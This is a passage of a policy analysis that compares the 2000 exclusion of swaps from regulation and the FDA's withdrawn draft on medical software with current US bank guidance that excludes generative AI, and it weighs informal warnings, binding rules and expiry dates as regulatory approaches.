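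In *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Michel (2015) calls it a "faulty premise" that swaps contributed to the crisis because they were unregulated. Michel argues that federal regulators already supervised the banks that traded them. That is a fair point about banks, but AIG was not a bank, and the inquiry considered its federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, weak.

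The majority's own findings also limit how much the exclusion can explain. The majority wrote that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and did not use it, citing as its main example the Federal Reserve's failure to set mortgage-lending standards. Credit default swaps made up only about a tenth of over-the-counter derivatives at the end of 2007, and the much larger market in interest-rate swaps did not cause comparable losses.

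The exclusion made it easier for AIG to sell protection it couldn't pay for, and it kept regulators from seeing the connections between firms. These effects made the crisis worse and the rescue more expensive. The exclusion probably did not cause the housing bubble, since the bad mortgages would have existed without it.

#### The reversal in 2010

Gary Gensler had supported the 2000 Act as a Treasury official. As chairman of the CFTC ten years later, he told the inquiry that derivatives "played a central role" in the crisis and that Congress was about to regulate the market comprehensively for the first time (Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). The Dodd-Frank Act became law three weeks later. It required dealers to register and report their swaps, and to pass many standardised ones through clearing houses, which stand between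 buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, more than 12 years after the exclusion.

### The FDA's draft policy on medical software

The FDA began writing a software policy after a series of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine. Earlier versions had hardware that could stop an overdose, but the manufacturer removed it and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave some patients in the United States and Canada up to 100 times the prescribed dose. *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez, 2014) notes that operators saw so many cryptic error messages that they learned to ignore them, and that the manufacturer's first safety review did not cover the software. The FDA had cleared the machine as "substantially equivalent" to an older product.

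In 1987 the FDA published a draft policy on software, revised in 1989, that promised the least regulation needed for reasonable safety and effectiveness. The policy would exempt software that gave medical advice, including early AI, if a competent person had time to check the advice before it affected a patient. A program that suggested a schedule of injections in advance could therefore be exempt, while one that prompted a nurse to inject immediately was more likely to need regulation.

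The FDA withdrew the draft policy in 2005 without ever finishing it, and later explained that software had become too varied and complex for a single policy. Cortez writes that lawyers kept using the withdrawn draft to advise clients because they had nothing else as concrete.

The draft left some software regulated. The FDA reviewed many devices that contained software and issued guidance on particular problems. In 1996 it made a binding rule on how manufacturers design and test devices, including their software. The gap was in software that only informed or advised people, and the FDA had no general account of which products it would regulate.

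#### Harm under the draft policy

Cortez sees a repeat of the Therac-25 accidents in the hundreds of radiation injuries that the New York Times reported between 2009 and 2011. In one case, staff gave a breast cancer patient three and a half times the prescribed dose in each of 27 sessions. They had programmed the machine wrongly, and at every session they missed an on-screen warning that a metal wedge for shaping the beam was out of place. The newspaper found 621 radiation mistakes in New York State between 2001 and 2008.

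These accidents are weaker evidence against the draft policy than they seem. The exemption for advisory software did not apply to radiation machines, which were regulated devices, and many of the mistakes involved people as well as software. The accidents are better evidence against the exemption's assumption that a competent person will catch a program's mistakes, since trained staff missed the same warning 27 times.

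In 2010 the FDA disclosed that it had received reports of 260 malfunctions, 44 injuries and six deaths involving health information technology, such as electronic records. Some systems had mixed up patients' data or miscalculated doses. The true numbers were probably higher because reporting was voluntary, but the reports do not show how many of these failures a stricter policy would have prevented.

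#### Whether software belonged in device law

Legal scholars disagree about what the FDA did wrong. Cortez thinks it kept a new product under its authority but never supervised it firmly enough. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that software was never a device. In Kim's view, treating it as one made a second mistake possible: the FDA cleared 96% of AI devices through a process that compares them with older products. Kim would assign AI to the FDA's drug reviewers or to a new, dedicated centre.

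The dispute over swaps was similar. Born thought that many swaps had come to resemble futures, while her opponents thought that futures law had never suited swaps. But a product that fits one framework poorly may still need rules. Kim wants stricter testing of medical AI, whereas Congress in 2000 excluded swaps from futures law and put almost nothing in its place.

### Informal warnings or binding rules

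*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends regulators who delay making rules while an industry is changing quickly. They can use "threats" instead, such as a warning letter or a guidance document that hints at enforcement. For example, if a company invents a new kind of loan, a regulator might warn it about a misleading advertisement long before anyone knows what a good rule would require. A formal rule made too early may rest on wrong guesses and be slow to change. Wu thinks informal methods are much harder to justify once an industry has settled.

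Some critics object to regulating by threat even in unsettled industries. Brito (2014) argues that threats no court could enforce weaken the rule of law. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) adds that officials often make these threats in private, so the public cannot examine them.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, accepts that regulators face uncertainty but objects instead that a tentative position can become a weak permanent one. Companies build their businesses around it and officials turn to other work, until a tragedy or major failure forces a change. He proposes that agencies use threats only briefly, as a step towards binding action. An agency that fears acting too early could, for instance, give its rule an expiry date.

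#### Testing Wu's argument

The early years of both cases fit Wu's argument. In 1987 nobody knew what medical software would become, and in 1993 parties still negotiated many swaps individually. But by 1998, standard contracts and a market of $72 trillion suggested a much more settled industry, so formal rules would have been the better choice under Wu's own test. The 2000 Act isn't an example of his method either, because a regulator cannot make a credible threat after Congress has removed its power to act.

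His argument has to allow for the risk that a warning will alert an industry to a danger to its business while the regulator is still too weak to act on it. This happened with the concept release of 1998. Born had proposed no rule, but dealers and other regulators reacted as though she had made a threat, and they persuaded Congress to stop her.

The FDA withdrew its medical software policy because software had kept growing and changing. Generative AI may also never stop changing. If rapid change justifies informal methods, regulators could then use them indefinitely, with no date on which to reconsider.

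#### Testing Cortez's argument

The FDA's experience supports Cortez well, since a draft written for the computers of the 1980s shaped legal advice for about 25 years. Swaps also fit, although the weak position there did not last through neglect. Powerful opponents made it permanent after the CFTC tried to reconsider it. The near-collapse of 1998 shows that a failure does not always lead to stricter rules, because the banks' private rescue let officials conclude that the market could handle its problems.

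Cortez points to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as a better model. It first relied on threats to stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, then made binding rules. But a binding rule can still fail if the agency's legal authority is doubtful. A court struck down most of the FCC's rules in January 2014. The FCC issued new ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck them down in January 2025.

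Stricter rules can also discourage innovation. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA moved from its strictest class to the middle one. Patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140% to 315% relative to comparison groups, which suggests that heavy regulation had been holding back new devices. But the middle class still has substantial requirements, so the result is better evidence for lighter rules than for no rules.

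### Expiry dates as a remedy

A temporary rule ends on a set date or after a set event unless the agency extends it. In January 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider such rules when they want to learn from experience and have the staff to review the results. In the recommendation, published in the Federal Register's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026), the Conference also warned that an agency may let a useful rule lapse by accident. Extending a rule normally requires a new proposal and another round of public comment. The agency must justify both the rule and its limited duration, according to The Regulatory Review's *Temporary Rules* (2026).

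Expiry dates may also discourage investment. Nielson (2023) argues that rules that are hard to change can encourage companies to invest because they know what to expect. A bank, for example, might hesitate to build a laboratory for testing LLMs if the rule requiring the tests could expire in two years.

The effect of an expiry date depends on whether it applies to the new rules or to the exclusion. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, has proposed that all rules in new frameworks for emerging technology expire within two years. If an agency missed the deadline, companies would have no rule to follow. If an exclusion expires instead, the older framework applies again unless the agency decides otherwise, so those who want the exclusion to continue must make a case for it.

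An expiry date would have made it harder for the CFTC to avoid reviewing its main 1993 swaps exemption, though it could not have guaranteed a better decision. If the exemption had been set to expire after five years, the CFTC would have had to consider in January 1998 whether swaps were still non-standardised. Born's opponents could not have kept the exemption merely by blocking her questions, but they could still have gone to Congress, as they did. The CFTC would also have had to protect existing contracts, since a sudden lapse could have put trillions of dollars of swaps in legal doubt.

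A binding FDA rule set to expire after four years might have required makers of advisory software to report malfunctions from 1989. By 1993 the agency would have had evidence about which programs were dangerous. But the FDA did not finish even a non-binding policy in 18 years, so it might well have let the rule lapse.

The agencies could easily have added an expiry date to the exclusion in the 2026 US bank guidance, by stating that generative and agentic AI would come within the guidance after two years unless they decided otherwise. Because the guidance is unenforceable, an accidental lapse of the exclusion would have done little damage.

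### Limits of the comparison

Swaps and medical software are not a fair sample of past exclusions. Commissions don't investigate exclusions that did no harm, so the cases with well-known results are likely to be those that went badly. Losses from swaps can also be more concentrated than losses from generative AI in banks. A few large swap contracts could ruin a company the size of AIG, whereas the bank uses of generative AI that the exclusion most clearly affects, such as drafting loan memos, tend to cause smaller losses spread over many customers.

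The swaps exclusion also had much more legal force than most of the AI exclusions, which are in guidance, drafts or optional insurance forms. Congress took away regulators' powers by statute, and only Congress could return them. US bank agencies can still act against unsafe practices that involve an LLM, and the OCC published a framework for its examiners within seven months. The FDA's draft is the closer comparison because the agency could have revised its policy at any time. It didn't do so for 16 years after 1989, which shows that an agency may leave a policy unchanged even when it is free to revise it.

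AI also changes much faster than swaps or medical software did. Twelve years passed between the exclusion of swaps and the first clearing requirements, and banks and AI developers may go through many generations of models in that time. A weak early position could therefore do damage sooner, before officials have noticed a pattern. It might also become irrelevant sooner, if companies stop using the systems that worried the regulator. An AI rule would need to expire soon after it took effect, but an agency can easily spend a year proposing a rule and considering comments. If the rule lasted only two years, officials would have to start work on its replacement with about a year of evidence.
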